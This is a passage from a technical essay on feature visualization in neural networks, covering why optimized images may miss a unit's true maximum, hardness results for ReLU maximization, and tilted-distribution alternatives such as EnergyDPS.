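One clear failure excludes the unit from the class, but no finite number of successes proves membership, because the function may have a narrow spike between the tested inputs. Only the architecture can provide proof, as it does for first-layer neurons and convergent networks. Otherwise the evidence is statistical. If 3,000 photographs drawn at random from the natural distribution all pass, the user can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one photograph in a thousand would fail. This bound doesn't apply to an optimized image far from every photograph. If the unit behaves like a ridge function only on photographs, its maximizer elsewhere needn't point along $w$, so the tests must also cover the region the search has visited.

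A user who runs these tests may no longer need the maximizer. For a ridge unit, any non-zero gradient gives the direction $w$. For a radial unit, the lines along two non-parallel gradients cross at the template. For a quadratic unit, the activation, gradient and second derivatives at any one input determine the whole function. A failed ridge test gives a lower bound on how many separate combinations of pixel values the unit depends on. If the gradients at the tested photographs span five dimensions, the unit depends on at least five such combinations, and its maximizer is a single point in that five-dimensional space.

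## The image an optimizer finds and the true maximum

The impossibility theorems and the formulas that recover affine, ridge and quadratic units all assume that the user has the unit's true maximizer. Gradient ascent produces an image with a high activation, but the user can't tell from the run whether another image would score higher.

### Stopping below the maximum

A unit with four inputs is enough to show the problem. Let each input lie between 0 and 1, and let

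$$f(x) = 2|x_1 - x_2| + 3|x_2 - x_3| + 2|x_3 - x_4| + 3|x_4 - x_1|.$$

Since $|t| = \mathrm{ReLU}(t) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-t)$, a network with one hidden layer of eight ReLU neurons computes this function exactly. Its maximum is 10, at $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. At $(1,1,0,0)$ the activation is 6, and every small change within the box lowers it, so an optimizer that arrives there stops. For instance, reducing $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.2 through the first term and subtracts 0.3 through the last.

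The result of the search depends on its starting point. The terms with weight 3 outweigh the others, so $x_1$ rises to 1 if it starts above $x_4$ and falls to 0 if it starts below, while $x_4$ does the opposite. $x_2$ and $x_3$ behave the same way. Half of random starts lead to an activation of 10 and the other half to 6, so five random starts have a 1 in 32 chance of all missing the maximum.

Restarts help much less with larger units. Suppose a unit sums 50 copies of $f$, each with its own four inputs. Its maximum is 500, but a run reaches it only if all 50 copies start on the right side, which has a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$. A typical run ends near 400, and even the best of a million runs would almost certainly stay below 480.

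Because this unit is convex, gradient descent could find its minimum, but convexity doesn't help gradient ascent find its maximum. For some simpler classes, such as affine units and ridge functions whose profile slopes upwards everywhere, gradient ascent on a ball can't get stuck short of the maximum.

### The hardness of exact maximization

Anyone who notices that the 50 copies don't interact can maximize them one at a time. When the terms share inputs in a complicated pattern, nobody knows a shortcut that always works. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) describes the general case, a unit that has one input for each node of a graph and adds up $|x_i - x_j|$ over all edges. The unit's maximum is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when the nodes are split in two. Finding that number is the maximum cut problem,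 which is NP-hard, so a fast method that always solved it would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

Hardness proofs for ReLU networks date back to 2017, when Katz and colleagues introduced the verification tool Reluplex. Their proof covers networks with a single hidden layer but needs more outputs than inputs, according to *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024). Weng and colleagues proved hardness for a single output in 2018, but only for networks with an arbitrary number of layers. The 2024 paper proves that even with one hidden layer and one output, it is coNP-hard to decide whether the output stays at or below a given value $t$ for every allowed input. Checking whether a feature visualization reaches the true maximum means solving this problem with $t$ equal to the image's activation.

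*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating the maximum within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1 per cent of the maximum would reveal whether the maximum is above zero, which is itself NP-hard to decide.

A ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions, so in principle one can always find its exact maximum by listing the regions, maximizing the affine function on each, and taking the largest result. With $\ell$ layers, at most $n$ neurons per hidden layer and $d$ inputs, this takes about $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ steps, apart from a polynomial factor. For two hidden layers ($\ell = 3$) of 100 neurons and only ten inputs, that is $10^{40}$. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical satisfiability,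 no algorithm can do substantially better in general. The problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single input if they can be arbitrarily deep.

Soltanalian shows that finding a network's maximum can remain hard even after a little random noise is added to the weights, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the weights lining up exactly. His networks encode a logical formula of $m$ clauses, with four ReLUs per clause. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the maximum is $m/3$, and if no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of them, the maximum is at most $0.3m$. The gap between these values and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to $m$, but the gap is larger for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, about 0.0005. This noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most $e^{-m/8}$. Therefore no exact verifier can have a polynomial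 expected running time on every such noisy network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all problems in NP quickly.

These results concern the worst network in a class. Soltanalian explicitly doesn't claim that typical trained networks are hard, and many individual networks may be manageable.

### Certified upper bounds

A *complete verifier* is a program that, given enough time, either finds an input that violates a stated property or proves that none exists. A user can locate the maximum by testing the property "the activation is at most $t$" and raising or lowering $t$ after each answer. If each answer halves the range, ten answers narrow an initial range of 10 to less than 0.01.

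The usual approach is to compute a quick upper bound and refine it where it is too loose. Consider

$$f(x) = |x_1 - x_2| + |x_2 - x_3| + |x_3 - x_1|$$

on the unit cube. Each term is at most 1, so the sum is at most 3. This bound is valid but too high, because the three terms can't all equal 1 together. Suppose we split the problem by the order of the inputs. If $x_1 \ge x_2 \ge x_3$, the sum simplifies to $2(x_1 - x_3)$, which is at most 2, and the other five orders give the same result. The true maximum is therefore 2. Splitting always produces the exact answer eventually, but a network with $k$ ReLUs can have up to $2^k$ on/off patterns. Verifiers are practical only when quick bounds let them discard large groups of patterns at once.

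The annual competition for these tools shows what they can handle. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 benchmarks, each with a total time limit of six hours. The benchmark networks include classifiers for small colour photographs. One benchmark is named after VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier whose standard version has about 138 million weights. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, computes fast bounds on a graphics processor and combines them with splitting. It also uses exact integer programming, but only for smaller networks. Another entrant, NNV, also offers a method for larger networks and inputs that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

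Those network sizes can mislead a reader about activation maximization. In the report's example competition problem, the tool must check a classifier's answer on all images within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of one handwritten digit. If each of the 784 pixels can move by $8/255$ in either direction, this neighbourhood takes up at most about $10^{-943}$ of the volume of the space of possible images. A similar check around an optimized image could prove that no image within $\varepsilon$ of it scores higher, but a higher-scoring image could still exist elsewhere.

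Exact maxima over a whole box are easier to find for toy networks. To check his formula, Soltanalian used a solver to maximize 18 networks of 72 to 188 ReLUs, built from formulas with four to seven variables. The results matched the predicted maxima to within $10^{-14}$. He chose these sizes only to test his formula, and solvers can handle larger networks. But the largest layer of Inception-V1 alone has more than 4,000 times as many values as the largest of these networks has ReLUs.

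A useful upper bound is sometimes known in advance. A class probability can't exceed 1, so if an image has a probability of 0.999, no other image can beat it by more than 0.001. Raw class scores, which Olah and colleagues preferred to maximize, have no such bound.

### A narrow peak in ten dimensions

A local maximum at least leaves the better peaks where a restart might find them. Other peaks are so narrow that restarts are practically useless. Let the input have ten values between 0 and 1, let $c$ be a point near the middle of the cube, and let

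$$f(x) = \max\{\,0.5\,x_1,\; 1 - 20\,\|x - c\|_\infty\,\}.$$

The second term is positive only inside a box of side 0.1 centered at $c$. The unit reaches its maximum of 1 at $c$. Outside the box, the unit equals $0.5x_1$, so its activation there is at most 0.5.

The box has a volume of $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$, so one random start in ten billion lands in it. A search that starts outside the box could still cross it, but the gradient there is $(0.5, 0, \dots, 0)$, so the search changes only $x_1$. The other nine values must already be in range, which has a probability of $10^{-9}$. A million runs would therefore have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the peak, and nearly all of them would stop at $x_1 = 1$ with an activation of 0.5.

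If a unit's peak is confined to a box in input space, the gradient outside the box is the same as it would be without the peak. Averaging gradients or taking smaller steps can't help, because no measurement made outside the box depends on the peak. To find it, the user would have to test an input inside the box, read the unit's weights, or know something about the unit in advance.

A limit on slope would be one such fact, but it would have to be strict. This peak has a slope of 20 in the sup norm. If the user knew that the slope never exceeded 5, the activation around a peak of height 1 would have to stay above 0.5 within at least 0.1 of its centre. That region is a box of side 0.2, which still fills only about $10^{-7}$ of the cube.

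This volume argument applies to peaks that the surrounding gradient doesn't point toward. In a trained network, gradient ascent regularly finds activations far above those any photograph produces, so at least some high peaks have broad slopes leading to them. Those results aren't evidence that narrow peaks are absent, because the searches would have succeeded either way.

### What the found image proves

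Let $\hat{x}$ be the image at which the search stopped. Anyone can run the network on it and confirm the activation, which proves that

$$f_{\max} \ge f(\hat{x}).$$

The image an optimizer finds proves that the unit can respond at least as strongly as it does to that image. This holds however the search worked, and no theorem about black boxes weakens it. The verification competition relies on the same fact. When two tools disagree, Kaulen and colleagues place the burden of proof on the tool that reports a violation, because it can supply an input for the organizers to check.

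The found image gives no upper bound on the unit's activation, and it is not evidence against other causes. Suppose a search on the unit that responds to dogs and cars stops at the radiator grille, with an activation of 6. This shows that the unit responds to something in that image, but if the user takes 6 for the maximum, the midpoint guarantee from Proposition 1 fails. The user predicts 3 for every photograph and expects to be off by at most 3, but for a dog face with an activation of 10, the prediction is off by 7.

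The impossibility theorems still hold despite this loss of information, but the positive results can fail. For example, the formula for a quadratic unit needs the curvature at the true maximizer and would return the wrong eigenvectors at another point on the sphere.

### Five restarts for each brain region

Restarts are the usual protection against a poor local maximum. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) shows how they can differ. Bladon and Bent applied activation maximization to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts the brain activity a scanner would record while someone watches a video. Their unit was the average predicted activity in one brain region. For each of seven visual regions, they ran five searches of 3,000 steps from different random seeds.

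The images for a given region had similar kinds of features. All five images for the fusiform face area, which responds preferentially to faces, contained features such as eyes, noses or jaws, though in different arrangements. Their final activations differed, and the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Even runs with identical seeds diverged, because the graphics processor's low-precision arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable.

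Two details of the study complicate this comparison. Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five face-area images in their main figure with the clearest face their method had ever produced, so the figure doesn't show five ordinary runs. Their searches maximized the target region's activity minus the average activity in the rest of the cortex, with a small penalty on the image's spectral energy. The run that activated the target region most may therefore not have scored highest on this objective.

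In the paper's table of activations, one search clearly missed its unit's maximum. The best image for V1, the first visual area of the cortex, gave a predicted V1 activity of 0.155, but the best image for V2, the next area, gave a V1 activity of 0.158. So 0.155 can't be the maximum for V1, although the search also penalized activity in other regions, which may explain the lower value. For the face area, the best optimized image reached 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a single photograph of a face. This shows only that the model's response can reach at least 0.339.

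Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by inspecting several restarts instead of taking the one with the highest activation. This is sensible if the aim is a readable picture. But a researcher who already expects the region to prefer faces will tend to pick the most face-like image, so that image is weaker evidence for the preference than the images from all the restarts together.

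Agreement among five restarts is also weaker evidence than it seems. If a second kind of image attracts 30 per cent of starts, all five runs will miss it about 17 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, five runs that agree rule out only alternatives that attract more than about 45 per cent of starts. The share of starts that lead to a peak also doesn't determine the peak's height, as the ten-dimensional example shows.

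### When the search never meets a photograph

More restarts can't fix a different problem, which is that the optimizer may never visit the kind of input the user cares about. Lemma 2 of Geirhos and colleagues states how bad this could be. Let $\pi$ be the distribution of all images the optimizer passes through when it maximizes a unit $f$, from the starting noise to the final image, and let $p$ be the natural distribution. Let $g$ be any other unit, however unrelated, with both activations non-negative and bounded. If $\pi$ and $p$ don't overlap, then there exists a network $N$ such that

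$$\Pr_{x \sim \pi}[N(x) = f(x)] = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr_{x \sim p}[N(x) = g(x)] = 1.$$

$N$ matches the first unit on every image the optimizer evaluates and the second unit on photographs. Theorem 1 compares functions that share only their extremes. In this case, a user could also record the activation of every intermediate image from any number of restarts and still learn nothing about how $N$ responds to photographs.

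The lemma proves only that such a network exists, not that ordinary training would produce one. It also covers only the activations along the path the optimizer follows on $f$. For a gradient search on $N$ to follow the same path, the gradients must match too, which requires some distance between the path and the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues consider the assumption of no overlap plausible because no image along the path resembles a natural one.

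Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an unmodified Inception-V1 processes visualizations differently from photographs. They produced ten visualizations for each of ten randomly chosen class units and compared the activations these caused in every layer with those caused by photographs of the same class. They measured similarity by rank correlation, rescaled so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, about the same as photographs of a different class. Their similarity rose in the last third, as expected near a unit that both kinds of image activate. A reviewer asked whether the visualizations scored low merely because they were unlike the training data, so the team repeated the comparison with two other photograph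 collections as baselines: ImageNet-V2, which has new pictures of the same classes, and NINCO, which has none of the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in either collection were still much more similar to one another than the visualizations were to ImageNet photographs of their class. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the visualizations may be much further from the training data than NINCO is. The test shows that the network can reach a high class score through intermediate activations quite unlike those that photographs of the class produce, but it covers only class units in one network, and a visualization with low similarity in earlier layers may still show the right features.

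## Why the highest-scoring image is not a typical one

Even a search that found the true maximum could return an image unlike anything the network normally receives. In a high-dimensional space, the most probable point of a distribution usually looks nothing like a random draw from it.

### The mode and the typical region

The *mode* of a distribution is the point where its density is highest. Suppose each of the $d$ pixel values in an image of static is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, with 0 as mid-grey. The density is proportional to $\exp(-\|x\|^2/2)$, so the mode is $x = 0$, a uniformly grey image. But a random image has a squared length that is the sum of $d$ squares averaging 1 each, so its length is close to $\sqrt{d}$. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) gives the exact statistics. The mean length is about $1/(4\sqrt{d})$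 below $\sqrt{d}$, and the spread stays of order 1 however large $d$ is. For a colour image 224 pixels on a side, $\sqrt{d}$ is 388, and nearly all draws have lengths between 385 and 391.

The region around the mode has a high density but hardly any volume. The space available at distance $r$ from the origin grows as $r^{d-1}$, which outweighs the falling density until $r$ reaches about $\sqrt{d}$. *StressDream* (2026) describes this as the difference between probability density and probability mass. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the mass near the mode (their Lemma F.4):

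$$\Pr\left(\|X\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\right) \le \exp\left(-\tfrac{9d}{64}\right).$$

For $d = 150{,}528$ the exponent is $-21{,}168$, so the probability is below $10^{-9193}$.

An image can have a typical length and still be extremely unusual. Erhan and colleagues fixed the image's length, which for the Gaussian means searching the sphere of radius $\sqrt{d}$. If a unit computes $w \cdot x$ with $\|w\| = 1$, its maximizer on that sphere is $\sqrt{d}\,w$, with an activation of 388. On random draws, $w \cdot x$ is a standard Gaussian and almost always lies between $-4$ and 4. *Bayesian inference* (2024) gives an example in 30 dimensions, where none of 100,000 random vectors had a coordinate close to the typical vector length, so none pointed along an axis.

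### What a regularizer adds

Lemma F.2 of Zhou and colleagues applies the idea of a mode to visualization. An image that maximizes $f(x) - \lambda R(x)$ also maximizes

$$\pi(x) \propto \exp\big(f(x) - \lambda R(x)\big),$$

because the exponential function is increasing. The factor $\exp(-\lambda R(x))$ acts as a prior, a distribution over images before the unit is taken into account. If $R$ penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, this prior favours smooth images, and the smoothness of the result may come from $R$ instead of the unit.

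For an affine unit $w \cdot x + b$ with the penalty $\lambda\|x - x_0\|^2$ and unrestricted pixel values, $\pi$ is exactly a Gaussian centred on $x^* = x_0 + w/(2\lambda)$, with variance $1/(2\lambda)$ in each pixel value. Draws from $\pi$ lie about $\sqrt{d/(2\lambda)}$ away from $x^*$, so the optimized image resembles none of them. But the image is their average, and a user who knows that the unit is affine can still recover $w$ from it. Zhou and colleagues conclude from the Gaussian bound that one optimized image can be a poor proxy for a feature's meaning, but the bound shows only that the image isn't a representative sample.

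Imperfect optimization doesn't make the result more representative. Suppose that an optimizer stops within distance $r$ of the mode with probability at least $1 - \eta$, and let $\rho$ be the distribution of its results. Lemma F.6 states that

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \rho) \ge 1 - \eta - \pi(\text{ball of radius } r \text{ around the mode}).$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here the event is landing in the ball, which the optimizer nearly always does but a random draw may almost never do. For the standard Gaussian in 150,528 dimensions, the distance is still practically $1 - \eta$ even if $r$ is 194, half the length of a typical draw. The lemma doesn't cover runs that stop at a distant local maximum.

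The user also can't tell from the mode how spread out the distribution is, because $x^*$ is the mode of $\exp(\beta(f - \lambda R))$ for every positive $\beta$, whether the distribution is nearly flat or tightly concentrated.

### The tilted distribution

Zhou and colleagues propose describing a unit by a distribution of images instead of a single one. They start from the natural distribution $p$ and consider every distribution $q$ whose mean activation is at least some target $m$. Among these they choose the one closest to $p$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

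$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right],$$

which is 0 when $q$ and $p$ are equal and positive otherwise. The answer is the tilted distribution,

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta f(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\beta f(x)}\big].$$

To see why, substitute the formula for $q_\beta$ into the divergence of any other candidate:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[f] - \log Z(\beta).$$

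The first term is never negative, and the mean activation is at least $m$, so the divergence is at least $\beta m - \log Z(\beta)$. The distribution $q_\beta$ reaches this bound when its mean activation is $m$. The target $m$ determines $\beta$, because the mean activation under $q_\beta$ rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of $f$ under $q_\beta$. If $m is no higher than the natural mean, $\beta$ is 0 and the solution is $p$.

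Suppose that 1 per cent of natural photographs show dog faces, on which the invented unit's activation is 10, and 4 per cent show car fronts, on which it is 6. On the rest it is 0. Tilting changes the mixture as follows:

| $\beta$ | Dogs | Cars | Everything else | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4% | 95% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 25% | 29% | 6.1 |
| 1 | 93% | 7% | 0.4% | 9.7 |
| 2 | 99.9% | 0.1% | almost 0% | 9.99 |

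At $\beta = 0.5$, a quarter of the images show the cars that the maximizer leaves out. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the highest activations and the cars disappear.

### Comparison with a threshold

A simpler way to get a distribution is to keep only the natural images whose activation exceeds a threshold. Zhou and colleagues show that this truncated distribution is also the closest to $p$, but under the stricter requirement that every image must pass the threshold.

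One objection concerns *boundary mass*, the share of the kept images that exceed the threshold by less than a small margin $\delta$. When high activations are rare, many of the kept images may barely exceed the threshold. For small $\delta$, the boundary mass is $\delta$ times the density of activations at the threshold, divided by the probability of exceeding it. Tilting the distribution before selecting images lowers this share, because it gives more weight to images further above the threshold.

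Truncation can also be unstable. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 changes the invented unit's kept images from 80 per cent cars and 20 per cent dogs to all dogs. By Lemma D.8, the KL divergence from the lower threshold's distribution to the higher one's is infinite if any images lie between the thresholds, however close the thresholds are. This often overstates the problem, because the divergence in the opposite direction is the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares of images kept, which is close to 0 if few images lie between the thresholds.

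Total variation distance allows a fairer comparison. If activations follow a standard Gaussian, a small increase in mean activation changes the tilted distribution by 0.40 per unit of increase, whatever the starting mean. The same increase changes the truncated distribution by 1.25 per unit when the threshold is 0 and by about 3.5 per unit when it is 3.

The tilted distribution is at least as close to $p$ as the truncated distribution with the same mean activation (Theorem D.14). For the invented unit, a threshold of 5 gives a mean of 6.8 and a divergence of $-\log 0.05 \approx 3.00$, while the tilted distribution with that mean has a divergence of about 2.24. The theorem follows from the definition of the tilted distribution, which minimizes the divergence among all distributions with at least that mean. Zhou and colleagues separately assume that low divergence amounts to interpretability.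 Every image above the threshold is a natural photograph that strongly activates the unit, but 22 per cent of the tilted distribution's images don't activate it at all. A viewer who doesn't know which ones those are may find the truncated set easier to interpret.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the methods on points in a plane. The natural distribution was a mixture of four Gaussians. The score depended only on a point's direction from the origin and ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 4 over the natural distribution.

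| Mean score | Method | Boundary mass ($\delta = 0.05$) | TV from natural distribution | TV after raising the mean by 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Threshold | 0.0103 | 0.203 | 0.0168 |
| 5 | Tilted | 0.0101 | 0.150 | 0.0126 |
| 6 | Threshold | 0.0140 | 0.418 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | Tilted | 0.0104 | 0.314 | 0.0147 |
| 7 | Threshold | 0.0186 | 0.620 | 0.0346 |
| 7 | Tilted | 0.0083 | 0.510 | 0.0187 |

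The tilted distribution does better throughout, as the theory predicts, but the boundary problem is small here. Even at a mean of 7, fewer than 2 per cent of the images above the threshold are within 0.05 of it.

### Tests on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues draw images from the tilted distribution using a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, computes how changes to the image would affect the unit's activation, and adjusts the noisy image slightly to raise that activation.

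They applied it to DINOv3, a vision model. Their units were features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, which they trained on the activity of an intermediate layer for a million ImageNet images. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO, a form of activation maximization, and DiffExplainer, which optimizes the text prompt of an image generator. They tuned each method to reach roughly the activation of the four highest-scoring dataset images, and obtained these results for 100 random features:

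| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Scores from four human raters (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.5 | 1.0 to 2.8 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.8 | 2.3 to 3.6 |

QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The human raters saw four images per feature without knowing which method had produced them, described what the images had in common, and scored how clear the common element was. All four human raters gave EnergyDPS the highest score, as did two AI raters. The published averages for the human raters (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) differ slightly from the averages of their individual scores (2.02, 1.79 and 2.88), but EnergyDPS scores highest in both sets.

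These results show that EnergyDPS produces clearer images at a similar activation, but the raters never had to predict the unit's response to new inputs, so we don't know whether the images would help anyone do that. Sets of images also score higher when they share a single concept. Four accurate samples for the dog-and-car unit would often have no concept in common and so score badly. When GPT-5.4 scored EnergyDPS images for 100 individual neurons, 28 per cent got above 2.5, compared with 74 per cent for transcoder features. Zhou and colleagues suggest that neurons mix several concepts. If so, a low score may reflect an accurate picture of a mixed unit.

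An image that maximizes a feature's activation can leave out other things the feature responds to. For one feature, samples with lower activations contained green, court-like surfaces and line markings, often without a visible ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball became prominent and the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the highest-activation samples could reasonably conclude that the feature detects tennis balls and miss its response to courts.

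In another experiment, researchers added a second objective that rewarded images for matching a written description of a great white shark. The images changed greatly as they matched the description more closely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Very different images can therefore activate a feature almost equally, and an added objective can determine which of them the viewer sees.

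### Recovering the unit from the distribution

A user who knew both the tilted and the natural distribution in full could recover the unit. Taking logarithms of the formula for $q_\beta$ gives

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q_\beta(x)}{p(x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)$$

wherever $p(x)$ is positive. If the user knows $\beta$, this determines $f$ up to a constant on all natural images. The mean activation $m$ then supplies the constant, which must equal $m - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p)/\beta$. By contrast, full knowledge of a truncated distribution shows only which natural images exceed the threshold.

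For the invented unit at $\beta = 0.5$, tilting raises the share of cars from 4 to 24.8 per cent and lowers the share of everything else from 95 to 29.3 per cent. The natural logarithms of the ratios of new share to old are 1.83 for cars and $-1.17$ for everything else. Dividing their difference, 3, by 0.5 gives 6, which is the difference in activation between cars and everything else. The images above the maximizer's level of detail therefore carry quantitative information only through how often they occur.

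This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because the full distribution contains far more information than the extremes. But the distribution is also as complicated as the unit itself, and a person sees only a handful of samples from it. Four samples contain no car 32 per cent of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 75 per cent of the time at $\beta = 1$.

Samples almost never reveal rarer causes of high activation. Suppose a second unit matches the first except on one photograph in a million, where its activation is 10 instead of 0. At $\beta = 0.5$, tilting makes those photographs about 46 times as common, but a set of four samples still includes one less than 0.02 per cent of the time. The two units would nearly always produce indistinguishable sets of samples, although their activations differ by the whole range on some natural images.

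### Dependence on the generator

Nobody has access to the natural distribution, so EnergyDPS tilts the distribution of a trained generator instead. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations depend on which generator is used. When they replaced their ImageNet generator with one trained on 70,000 photographs of faces, the QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while the NRQM score barely changed.

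An inaccurate generator leads to errors in the estimate of $f$. If the generator's distribution is $p_\theta$ but the user compares the samples with $p$, the formula for $f$ gives an estimate of $f(x)$ that is off by $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(p_\theta(x)/p(x))$, apart from a constant. For example, if the generator produces cars half as often as they occur naturally, the user would estimate the unit's activation for cars at about 4.6 instead of 6. If the generator never produces cars, tilting cannot make them appear.

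Zhou and colleagues also note that a generator of natural images may miss unnatural inputs that matter to the model.

### Bias in the sampler

The samples may not follow the tilted distribution even if the generator is perfect. At each step, an exact method would average $e^{\beta f}$ over all the finished images that the current noisy image could become. EnergyDPS instead evaluates $f$ at the average of those images. If an early noisy image could become either a dog or a car, the average may be a blur that barely activates the unit, and the gradient of $f$ there may be a poor guide to either. Zhou and colleagues prove that exact guidance would give the right distribution and describe their own method as an approximation of that guidance.

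That approximation comes from diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), a method for tasks such as sharpening blurred images. Porteous, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Posterior Sampling*, tested it on a mixture of two Gaussians. Correct samples would be split evenly between the two Gaussians, but DPS put about 99 per cent of its samples in one. A similar bias in a feature visualization could make a unit that responds equally to two kinds of image appear to respond to only one.

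*Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPS behaves more like a search for the mode than like a sampler. In a test on enlarging low-resolution images, 50 DPS samples for the same input had an average standard deviation of 0.045 per pixel, compared with 0.394 for a generator trained for the task. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the paper prints the same figure, 0.3939, for an unrelated quantity in another table. The effect may also be weaker for EnergyDPS, because a low-resolution image restricts the result far more than one activation does. If it does carry over, EnergyDPS would still tend to some extent to produce images near a mode instead of typical ones, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

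EnergyDPS also switches off its guidance whenever the activation exceeds a preset cap $c$. This is equivalent to guiding with $\min(f, c)$, so even an exact sampler would not favour higher activations above the cap. In the two-dimensional example, where Zhou and colleagues could compute the denoising step exactly, EnergyDPS stayed closer to the natural distribution than either retrieval or regularized optimization. But the regularizer in that comparison only rewarded a larger vertical coordinate, so the result is weak evidence about the regularizers people use for images.

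### Photographs compared with Gaussian noise

The bound of $\exp(-9d/64)$ applies to a Gaussian distribution, which photographs do not follow. In 150,528 dimensions, the log-density of a Gaussian draw has a standard deviation of about 274, while the log-density at the mode is about 75,264 above the average. This gap makes it reasonable to define typical inputs as those whose log-density is close to the average, a definition that *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) discusses.

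Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a model to estimate the probability density of small ImageNet images and found that it varied substantially with an image's content, contrary to the usual assumption that it concentrates around one value. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) describes the pattern as a broad, lopsided distribution, with sparse, simple scenes at the high-density end and dense textures at the other. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) reports a similar shape for 50,000 ImageNet images, with an extra peak from greyscale pictures. No single level of density is therefore typical of all ordinary photographs.

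The mode also differs from typical draws outside the Gaussian example. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density and found cartoon-like drawings and blurry pictures, which the usual samplers don't produce and the training data didn't contain. The most probable images may also differ between density models. The model in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) gives sharper ImageNet photographs a higher density than blurrier ones. Replacing a handmade regularizer with a learned density would therefore not be enough to make an optimized image typical, because the search would still be for a mode.

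## How much of a unit's activity lies near its maximum

A researcher can find out how unusual a unit's high activations are by running the network on a large collection of photographs and drawing a histogram of the unit's activations. The upper *tail* of the histogram contains the few photographs that activate the unit most. A *quantile* is the activation below which a given fraction of the photographs fall. For example, 99 per cent of them fall below the 0.99 quantile, also called the 99th percentile. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 photographs, so for any unit about 500 of them lie above the 99th percentile and about 50 above the 99.9th.

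Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, plotted histograms of the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units. Each had a single hump and a tail that thinned out smoothly. They therefore expected photographs at the 95th percentile to activate a unit in much the same way as photographs at the very top. But a single hump is weak evidence for this, because two different causes can combine to produce one. If dog faces and car fronts were equally common and their activations followed bell curves of the same width, the combined histogram would show two humps only if the two averages were more than two standard deviations apart.

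### When the top images share the wrong theme

Suppose that a collection of 100,000 photographs contains 100 dog faces and 4,000 car fronts. The invented unit responds to them as follows:

| Photographs | Number | Activation | Share of summed activation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog faces | 100 | 10 | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| Car fronts | 4,000 | 6 | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Everything else | 95,900 | 0.1 | 27.7% | 4.1% |

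The 0.1 per cent of photographs that activate the unit most are all dog faces, but cars account for more than two thirds of the summed activation. Photographs with neither a dog nor a car contribute over nine times as much as the dogs because there are so many of them.

Summed activation depends on where zero is. If the unit's activation were higher by 1 on every photograph, the next layer could cancel the difference by adjusting its bias, yet the share of summed activation from "everything else" would rise to 78 per cent. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, would stay the same, and the cars account for an even larger share of it. A researcher who sampled photographs from across the histogram would easily notice the cars, since every photograph between the 96th and 99.9th percentiles shows one.

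### Optimized images and the best photographs

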